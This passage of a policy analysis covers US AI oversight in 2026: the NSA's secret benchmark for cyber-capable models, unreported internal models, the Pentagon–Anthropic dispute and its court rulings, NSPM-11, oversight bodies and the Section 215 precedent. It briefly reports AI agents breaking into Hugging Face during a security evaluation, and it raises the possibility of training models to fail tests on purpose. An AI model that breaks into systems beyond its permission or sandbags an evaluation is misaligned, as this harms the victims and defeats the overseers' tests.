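| | Text of the order | Reports on the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
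| Open models | No mention | Excluded |
| Who decides | The NSA's director, after consulting others | Officials from several agencies take part in the review |
| Stage | Models "under development" | Officials prefer models close to public release |
| Handling | Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property | High-security storage, limited staff access and detailed logs |

The reported definition is vaguer than the order's. Officials can compare a benchmark score with a threshold, but the framework apparently doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies, "you know what I mean".

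The exclusion of open models appears only in the reports. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that the exclusion covers the models Washington worries about most, those of Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. This matters little in practice, because a Chinese developer would be unlikely to volunteer, and the NSA can download and test an open model once it is public. The exclusion matters more for American open models, because officials lose early warning about them. If one of these models could hack as well as Mythos 5, officials might not be able to test it until its public release.

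### One model's path through the process

Suppose a mid-sized American company that wasn't at the August meeting trains a closed model, and its engineers find it far better than its predecessor at breaking into networks.

The company must first decide whether to contact the government. It doesn't know the threshold or which hacking tasks count towards it, and has no published instructions for making contact. If it stays silent, neither its rivals nor the public will know that it had such a model or considered contacting the government.

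If the company does ask, officials run the benchmark. They may tell the company the result, but the company can't check the tests for mistakes or bad luck. If the benchmark had 100 separate tasks and the model could be expected to solve half of them, its score would vary between about 40% and 60% from one test to another, so chance could decide whether it reached a threshold of 50%.

The director then decides whether to designate the model. The order doesn't require the director to explain the decision, and it provides no appeal. A rival with a similar model can't use the decision to predict its own result, because it doesn't know the decision was made.

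During the 30 days of access, the company may not know everything the NSA does with the model. The agency could test the model's dangers, use it to find weaknesses in classified networks, or look for flaws in other companies' software. The equities process should govern whether the agency discloses those flaws, but the company would not learn what the board decided. Thirty days may also be too short. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, their colleague Theo Bearman noted that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach conclusions in the time companies gave them. He also wanted the framework to state how companies should act on the findings. The order does not prevent a company from releasing a model that did badly in the tests.

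Next, the company and officials choose the trusted partners. Section 2 comes closest to giving a public criterion. It tells officials to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. A utility left out will not know whether officials rejected it or never considered it, and a security company may find that a competitor has had the model for weeks.

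Finally, the company releases the model. Customers can't tell whether the company asked for a review, whether the government tested the model, or what the tests found.

### The case for a secret benchmark

Secret tests are harder to game. A company that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them to avoid the delay, or to do well on them if it thought a designation would impress customers. Published tasks and their answers can also end up in training data by accident, which inflates later models' scores.

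A realistic hacking test may also reveal how the NSA works. If the test used an unpatched flaw or a copy of a sensitive network, publishing it would give attackers a target. Even the list of skills the agency tests could show a foreign government which attacks worry American officials.

Companies want confidentiality for their own reasons. The Congressional Research Service says participants may face probing questions about a model's design, training data and safety tests. Few would volunteer if rivals could read the answers. The Service also warns that collecting such details in federal systems could attract hackers, so the details could be stolen even if the government keeps them from the public.

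These are good reasons to protect the test tasks and the companies' answers. They are weaker reasons to hide the threshold, and they hardly justify hiding a framework about who may apply and how officials handle a model. In 2017 the government published a charter for a similarly sensitive process, deciding whether to disclose software flaws. The charter sets out the criteria, deadlines and voting rules, while individual decisions stay secret.

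### Objections from left and right

In September, more than 25 organisations wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the letter came from groups on the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation had already argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what it contains.

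Stan's own objection is about competition. The largest companies commented on the draft and saw the final version, while officials mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. A company that knows the rules can plan its launch around them. Smaller developers also fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. But companies outside the scheme avoid its delays, as Nolan notes, so the scheme could help or harm competition. The effect depends largely on whether customers treat a government test as a mark of quality, which is hard while the results are secret.

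The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement in which the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, because nobody outside the agency can catch a technical error. The federation also objects that there are no criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation qualifies.

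This leaves room for favouritism. Officials could include a political ally, or leave out a company that had criticised them, and give national security as the reason. There is no public evidence that they have done so under the framework, but no published record would reveal it. Without knowing even how many models have been tested and designated, outsiders cannot tell whether the scheme is strict, lenient or unused.

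Some critics object to the scheme itself. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants the work done by an agency that the public can see and question, and is co-sponsoring a bill to give it to a civilian-led body. That change might not satisfy Thierer, who wants less government control.

### How much partial publication would solve

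The Federation of American Scientists proposes opening parts of the process without revealing the tests. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the testing standards as outsiders, while federal officials kept the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money because their outside work is limited. However, they do depend on the government, particularly the Pentagon, so they would be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting pressure from the NSA.

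Publishing the partner criteria would do little harm, because knowing that a water utility qualifies doesn't help anyone cheat on a hacking test. Without exposing a test or a company's secrets, the government could also publish the application procedure, the maximum time for each step and a way to ask for a second review by cleared experts.

Statistics are harder to publish safely. Only a few companies build models at this level, so a report that the NSA had designated one model in a given month might reveal which model it was. The government could avoid this by waiting until the models were public, then releasing yearly totals of how many were tested, how many were designated and how many were released without changes.

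The NSA could keep its threshold secret and still let others check it later. In April, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its descriptions of unpatched flaws so that it could later prove what it had known. The NSA could, in the same way, publish a hash of the document that sets out its tests and threshold. If officials later declassified the document, anyone could check whether they had changed the standard just before judging a particular company. Members of Congress with access to the document could check sooner.

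These measures would address most complaints about missing criteria, appeals and figures while protecting the most sensitive details. They would not satisfy people who object to an intelligence agency running the scheme. They also would not prove that the tests predict real attacks, which only people who can see the tests can judge.

### Is the scheme compulsory in practice?

Section 3 does not mention purchasing, and no published contract term requires a company to take part in testing. One argument for still calling the scheme compulsory is that the government buys a great deal of AI, so a company that refuses a review could lose contracts. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described technology companies as pitching safety ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing". This suggests that the companies were thinking about their contracts, but not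 that officials had made testing a condition of them.

The threat would also work better against a company whose product has close substitutes than against the maker of the best model, which is harder for an agency to drop. The White House, for example, let the NSA continue to use Mythos Preview despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. NSPM-11, the June memorandum on adopting AI, directs agencies to use several suppliers, which would make any one of them easier to replace.

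The June export order is better evidence of pressure. After it, developers needed the government's agreement for any model as strong as Mythos, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request more than a month before the framework was ready. A leading developer would therefore take a serious risk by refusing a review, regardless of section 3's terms on licences. The scheme does seem voluntary for smaller companies, and many may not be able to join.

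### Models that stay inside the company

The order ties the government's 30 days of access to a planned release. If a company never plans to share a model with partners, that period never begins. The company's staff can use the model to write software, do research or build the next model without the government knowing the model exists.

The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". The institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. If time horizons double every four months, the internal models' horizons would be about 1.4 times as long. But the lead can be longer for a particular model. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. If a 30-day government review had come just before the release,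 OpenAI's staff would have had the model at least three months before federal testers.

The section lets developers ask about models "under development", which could include internal ones. But in August officials reportedly advised submitting models close to public release, which suggests that internal models are not the focus. Joe O'Brien of IAPS wants the NSA to explicitly consider internal models, including those a company never plans to release. He expects companies to keep some of their best models private because releasing them could lead to misuse and because the models speed up the companies' own research.

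A model can do harm before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, some of them running on an unreleased model, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. A review 30 days before launch would probably have come too late to prevent this. The reported limits on staff access might help during the review. Nolan interprets them as requiring a company's own employees to stop or reduce their use of the model, but the reports don't make clear whose employees the limits cover.

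The America First Policy Institute proposes three remedies. Officials could interpret the existing framework to include internal models, the president could require companies to provide access to them, or companies could report on their best internal models regularly, perhaps monthly. The institute wants the duty to begin when a model matches or exceeds the company's best existing model. A company can judge this roughly without knowing a secret threshold. But developers save many versions of a model during training, and each may be slightly better than the last, so officials would have to decide how large an improvement counts. A compulsory version would also need a legal basis outside section 3.

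California already requires companies to report some information about their internal use of AI models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies most strictly to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The office receives the company's conclusions but not the model, and the public does not see the summaries. Still, the office has a legal right to information that the NSA can only request under the federal scheme.

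The EU's AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission when a model passes a set amount of training computation, and to report serious incidents involving the most powerful models. Most of these duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so they may largely not cover a model that stays inside an American laboratory. California also requires incident reports, but mostly for cases involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. That may be why Axios found that state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face.

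### From August to December 2026

On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not name the companies taking part in the testing scheme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), or indicate whether the scheme was fully running or whether any company had used it (ExecutiveGov, 2026, *Tim Kosiba*).

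His request went beyond the order, which covers only models above the threshold. It also mixed testing with buying, because he made it while explaining how the NSA would get better AI for its own work. A company that hands over a model for a safety test may therefore also be demonstrating it to a customer. That could encourage companies to take part, but it also gives the NSA a reason to value the hacking skill it is supposed to assess as a danger.

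In September, Axios reported that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model caused harm. The breach at Hugging Face had made this gap more obvious. Sources said it was also still unclear whom to contact and who would review a model.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named using his preferred term for AI. His post, reproduced in AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), lists four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it; Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force must review AI risks and the government's channels for reporting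 incidents, then recommend improvements under existing powers.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October. Its report is due around 12 February 2027, counting 120 days from that date. The force also asked the president's science advisers for a study of cyber risks, biological and dual-use risks, and the control of models. It did not discuss new laws at its first meeting. Semafor's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) likewise found that the force was concentrating on current law.

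Michael is responsible for building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and safeguard bypasses. This could close part of the reporting gap, including for internal models, because an incident can happen long before a model is released. But the reports would go to officials rather than the public. A company might also hesitate to report a failure to a Pentagon official whose department buys its models, although the force's leaders have warned that they will not tolerate late notification.

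The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. It will coordinate prosecutions and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It could pursue people who misuse AI, but it has no announced role in the NSA's benchmark.

On 3 December the administration met six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and a committee of each company's board should aim to meet by then to review compliance.

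The auditors could examine internal models that the NSA never sees, because the promised controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. However, each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and the White House statement includes no commitment to publish the findings. Both deadlines fall before the Super Intelligence Force is due to report, so Clayton's group can check whether the companies met them.

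## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the oversight of classified uses

A government can test a model thoroughly and still use it in ways its maker or the public would oppose. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over two such uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without a human decision. Two courts have since ruled on how the Pentagon treated the company, but neither had to decide whether the military may use AI for these purposes. On classified networks officials decide that, and few outsiders can check their decisions.

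### How a contract dispute became a ban

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

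In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept the wording, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain.

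On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors also had to certify that they weren't using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic was the first American company to receive this kind of designation.

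One of the Pentagon's reasons was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, according to a memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Press reports in the court record indicate that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Neither side has published the conversation, so outsiders can't tell whether the executive was objecting or only asking.

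Within a day of Trump's announcement, OpenAI reached an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. An extract OpenAI published allowed "all lawful purposes" but barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, the company added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In July it described its limits more simply. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI as ruling out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions".

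OpenAI's limits look much like the ones over which Anthropic lost its contract. The main difference seems to be that OpenAI's published wording on weapons refers to existing law and Pentagon policy, while Anthropic wanted its two bans to apply even where the law allowed the use. OpenAI argued that its contract fixed the rules as they stood in February 2026, so a later change in policy would not loosen them. Large parts of the contract remain secret, so outsiders cannot confirm this.

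### Two laws, two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares how the laws define the risk. Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers similar acts by "any person", and ends with the broader phrase "otherwise manipulate".

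On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside the designation under section 3252. She found that a company enforcing its contract in good faith was not an adversary committing sabotage. She also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech because it acted from "a desire to make a public example" of the company, according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an account on the partisan site Freedom Bunker that draws on CNBC's reporting.

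On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company had noble intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court also allowed Hegseth to break with Anthropic completely instead of reviewing each contractor's uses of Claude.

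Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive because the words around it include "sabotage" and "maliciously". She warned that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. National Law Review adds that a company able to cut off a customer for not paying could also count as a risk. The secretary would still have to find that removing the product was necessary for national security, but the court examined that finding so lightly in Anthropic's case that this requirement might not protect many suppliers.

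The two courts could reach opposite results on the meaning of "supply chain risk" because they were interpreting different laws, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion about the law in her case. Their free speech rulings are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit found that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

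On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November because it saw no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expected the court to grant the request because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

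### Moving classified work to other models

The 6 March order gave the Pentagon until 2 September to remove Claude. The Pentagon missed that deadline by at least a week. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Nobody has published a figure showing that it did.

CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied that it wasn't using the model for "war activities", supply-chain activities or anything Anthropic refused to do, which doesn't rule out other uses.

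The military kept relying on Claude after calling it a risk. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that American forces used Claude to identify almost a thousand targets on the first day of the war with Iran. This makes it harder to believe officials thought Claude might fail at any moment. But it also supports Michael's complaint about depending on one supplier, since a military that can't do without a model for even a few weeks has little choice but to accept its maker's terms.

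The ban applies to work for the Pentagon, but its limits are unclear. National Law Review questions whether it covers a contractor's personnel or accounting software that runs on Claude, and expects some contractors to drop Anthropic altogether to be safe. Other federal agencies can still buy the company's products. The NSA is part of the Pentagon but for a time had separate permission to use Mythos Preview. On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering its Mythos 5.2 model to approved public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud. Teams elsewhere in government could therefore apply for Anthropic's strongest cyber model while the US government was fighting in court to keep the company out of the Pentagon.

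### Who should set the limits

Amodei explained his refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he thought current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets on their own. He also argued that the law had fallen behind the technology, so some surveillance could be legal only because Congress had not foreseen it. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

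The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the laws they pass should decide how the country defends itself. If a supplier can add its own prohibitions, the military's powers depend on the conscience of an unelected executive. It also argues that commanders need to know before a battle that their software will work. On CNBC, Michael complained that Anthropic prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, which would affect most of the companies that supply the military. His description goes well beyond the two limits in the court papers, and he did not explain the difference.

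Both sides appeal to democracy, but they disagree about what a supplier's refusal amounts to. A company that declines to sell a product for one purpose has no veto if the government can buy a good substitute. In February, however, Anthropic was the only supplier of a frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, which made its refusal more powerful than an ordinary company's. That is a good reason to hire more suppliers, as the Pentagon has done, but a weaker reason to forbid contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to surveillance or autonomous weapons.

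OpenAI wrote in July that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", and backed legislation on the riskiest military uses. Congress could resolve much of the dispute by passing limits that bind every supplier and agency. Until it does, the phrase "all lawful purposes" leaves the limits to whoever interprets the law. Nguyen and Horowitz write that the dispute left open who sets the limits, and they list the AI company, the executive, the courts and Congress as possibilities.

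### What a vendor can see on a classified network

On a classified network, requests and answers stay inside the government's systems, so a company can't monitor them as it does with a public product. Cleared staff may be able to help run the service, but they see only what the customer allows. OpenAI said in February that it would keep cleared employees involved and run its models only in the cloud, where it could control its own filters. It has not published how much those employees see.

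In the Maduro episode, for example, Anthropic raised the operation with its partner Palantir, and how much it could learn depended on what Palantir would share. No published account shows that Anthropic could look up how anyone had used its model.

Pentagon rules for AI coding tools, in force since September, also give the supplier no way to check whether its own terms are followed. The supplier must guarantee that it will not share the government's data and prompts or use them to train outside models. It must also let designated authorities audit and monitor use of the tool, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Development teams must record which models and versions they used. These protections are sensible, and the record could help an investigator.

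Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The claim is plausible for a network with no outside connection. The judges replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions "trapped in amber".

Training the model to refuse is therefore the only limit the company can enforce without seeing how the model is used. The D.C. Circuit counted such training as manipulation. The training also works poorly for both of Anthropic's bans, because a model has only the text or images it is given. An analyst who asks Claude to match two lists of telephone numbers may not mention that they belong to Americans. A model that ranks targets can't determine whether a person will review the list before anyone fires. A contract can forbid these uses, but the company would usually learn of a violation only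 from a customer, a whistleblower or the press.

### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

Because contracts are so hard to check, the government's own rules matter more. In October 2024, President Joe Biden set rules for the national security agencies in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and an accompanying public framework. The framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or removing humans from decisions critical to a president's order to use nuclear weapons. It labelled other uses "high-impact", including designating someone a suspected terrorist. Each agency had to list its high-impact uses in an annual inventory, and for each use it had to assess the risks, test the system and train its operators.

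The framework had weaknesses. An agency's chief AI officer could waive some requirements, and agencies sent their inventories to the White House rather than publishing them. But an inspector or a congressional aide could hold an agency to a written list of prohibitions and use its inventory to decide where to start looking.

Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders agencies to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff. It also bans suppliers from disabling or altering systems without approval, and agencies must enforce this by contract or other means. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year. They must report each waiver to two of the president's advisers,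 but the memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress.

NSPM-11 forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", censorship and ideological bias, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objects that the memorandum gives them few concrete steps to follow. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC also points out that some of the privacy wording mentions only citizens, although the Constitution protects other people in the United States too. The memorandum can't remove those rights, so the lack of a published list of banned or high-risk uses is the more serious loss, because overseers must now first work out what the rules are.

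Holding commanders accountable is reasonable, since they know what a system is for and can order staff to stop using it. But accountability depends on someone else finding out what happened, because a commander who misuses a secret system is unlikely to report it.

The memorandum's deadlines of 90 and 120 days fell on 3 September and 3 October. Several of the tasks could be complete without the public knowing.

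| Due in 2026 | Task | Does NSPM-11 provide for publication? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons | Not stated, but the existing version is public |
| 3 September | Set a policy for governing AI in national security systems | Not stated |
| 3 September | Issue an annex on sensitive matters | No, it is classified |
| 3 September | Plan computing power for the agencies | Not stated |
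| 3 October | Change purchasing so that new models arrive quickly | Not stated |
| 3 October | Write a joint strategy for AI risk and security | Yes, after review |
| 3 October | Submit standard methods for testing AI | Yes, "where appropriate" |

Public reports establish the outcome of only one of these tasks, the new weapons directive. The *Post* found that it had not appeared by the end of September, almost four weeks late, and it still seemed to be missing at the start of December.

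The directive governs one of the two uses at the centre of the dispute. The current version, from 2023, requires human judgement over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes continuing disagreement over what the term means. If the new version relaxes the requirement, more uses will fall within Pentagon policy, and a contract that permits all lawful uses will permit them too. The *Post* also reported that in early September American and Russian diplomats had removed a human check on AI-selected targets from draft United Nations guidelines. The draft was only advisory, and the State Department didn't comment, but the change suggests the administration is leaning towards requiring less human control.

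### Who can check the government

Several bodies can examine secret uses of AI, but the ones that see most can say least in public.

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and armed services committees of Congress | Secret briefings, budgets and reports | Testimony and documents, by subpoena; changes to funding and, through Congress, the law |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress | Agency records and officials' answers | Little, since agencies can reject its advice |
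| Inspectors general | Most records of their own agency | Documents, but not an end to a programme |
| Courts | Evidence in a case that someone has standing to bring | An end to a programme, if the case survives |
| People who file freedom-of-information requests | Unclassified records, often with passages removed | Release of records wrongly withheld, by suing |
| The press | Whatever its sources reveal | Nothing |

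The law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities. Committee members can question agency heads in secret and cut a programme's budget, but they have few technical staff and depend on agencies to describe programmes accurately. They also can't easily explain a secret objection to voters. A military use of AI that isn't an intelligence activity may go to the armed services committees instead. Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded hearings on NSPM-11, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Public hearings could examine the rules, though probably not the classified annex.

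A GAO report of 14 October 2026 offered a rare look at the weapons programmes. Its auditors surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are firmer. The office that teaches the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

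Inspectors general work inside agencies and can get records that the GAO might struggle to obtain. The defence secretary can stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect national security, though Congress must then be told. A president can remove an inspector general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen, including the Pentagon's. Inspectors general can only recommend that an agency change its conduct.

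Courts have the strongest powers, but a person who sues must first show that a programme harmed them, which is difficult when the programme is secret. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign surveillance law because the journalists and lawyers who sued couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their messages. Anthropic could show harm because it had received its exclusion notice by email, but a person whose records a classified model had searched would receive no notice.

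The government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence under the state secrets privilege, and a case may fail without that evidence. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in 1953 in *United States v. Reynolds*, in which three widows sued over the crash of a military aircraft testing secret equipment. The justices let the government withhold the accident report without reading it. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and gave no details of the secret equipment. Judges can read sensitive evidence in private, but they often defer to officials about the danger of releasing it.

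Freedom-of-information law exempts properly classified records and companies' trade secrets, and a military AI contract may fall under both exemptions. Reporters have learned more from sources. The press revealed Claude's part in the Maduro operation and the Iran war before any official report described either. But a source who reveals classified information risks prison, and a reporter with one document may not know what else the programme does.

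The EU's AI Act does not provide oversight of classified military uses, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company runs them. A company that sells the same system to an ordinary police force or a hospital must still comply with the Act for that use. European governments can therefore require a supplier to document the civilian version of a model while keeping the military version outside the Act.

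### The secret reading of Section 215

A secret interpretation can greatly expand what counts as "lawful", which Michael and the D.C. Circuit both treated as a workable limit. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed in 2001, let the government ask a secret court for business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the court accepted that almost every telephone record in the country was relevant, because the NSA might need any of them to trace a suspect's contacts. Phone companies then supplied the numbers, times and lengths of millions of Americans' calls every day, though not the conversations.

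Two members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, objected to the interpretation but weren't allowed to explain it. In 2011 Wyden could only warn the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how their government had secretly interpreted the law. Congress renewed the section that year without limiting it.

On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published a secret court order to the phone company Verizon, which the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could now show that the government held its records, and it sued. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the bulk collection of phone records. Congress ended the collection the following month. It also required the government to publish at least summaries of the secret court's most important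 opinions, and it allowed that court to hear from independent lawyers.

Defenders of the programme replied that it had always been under proper supervision. The intelligence committees had received regular briefings, more than a dozen judges had approved it over seven years, and the Justice Department had prepared classified papers for all members of Congress before the votes of 2010 and 2011. This argument is serious because most of the cleared overseers had supported the programme.

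But their supervision had large gaps. In 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass on the letter telling other members that the paper was available, so some voted without knowing about it. The judges heard only from the government, and for almost three years the NSA described its practice to them incorrectly. In early 2009 it was checking new records each day against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the court's standard of suspicion. Officials reported the mistake themselves, and the court tightened its control but kept approving the collection.

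Cleared overseers could correct breaches of the rules, but for seven years they did not change the legal interpretation behind them. Outside judges rejected that interpretation less than two years after they could read it, though a lower court in New York had first upheld it. The leak was probably decisive, because Congress had renewed the same law unchanged before the leak, and the lawsuit relied on the leaked order.

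An agency's lawyers could now decide, for example, that using AI to combine purchased location records is not "surveillance", and a contract for all lawful purposes would then allow that use. The 2015 reforms would not necessarily make the decision public, because they cover the secret court's opinions, and an agency doesn't need the court's permission to buy data.

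## Proposals for a secret national AI project

The classified uses described so far mostly depend on models that companies built for ordinary customers. Some writers and officials want the US government to take charge of building the most capable models in secure facilities. This would deliberately widen the gap, because outsiders could no longer use even a limited version of the best models.

### From The Project to the Genesis Mission

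Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for such a project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would take control of developing superintelligence, AI systems much smarter than humans. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. The researchers might still work for companies, which would contract with the government as Boeing does with the Pentagon. Companies could sell civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed.

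Aschenbrenner calls this mainly a prediction, but he also argues that government control would be better than private control. He thinks companies can't protect their models from foreign spies and that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He also expects competing companies to neglect safety, whereas a single project with a clear lead could slow down.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its top recommendation. According to MeriTalk, it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as humans at every kind of mental work. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies,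 so their orders would be filled before other customers'. Reuters noted that the Commission emphasised partnerships with companies but gave no specific investment strategy. The Commission was also less explicit than Aschenbrenner about secrecy, so its plan could produce anything from a subsidy to a closed laboratory.

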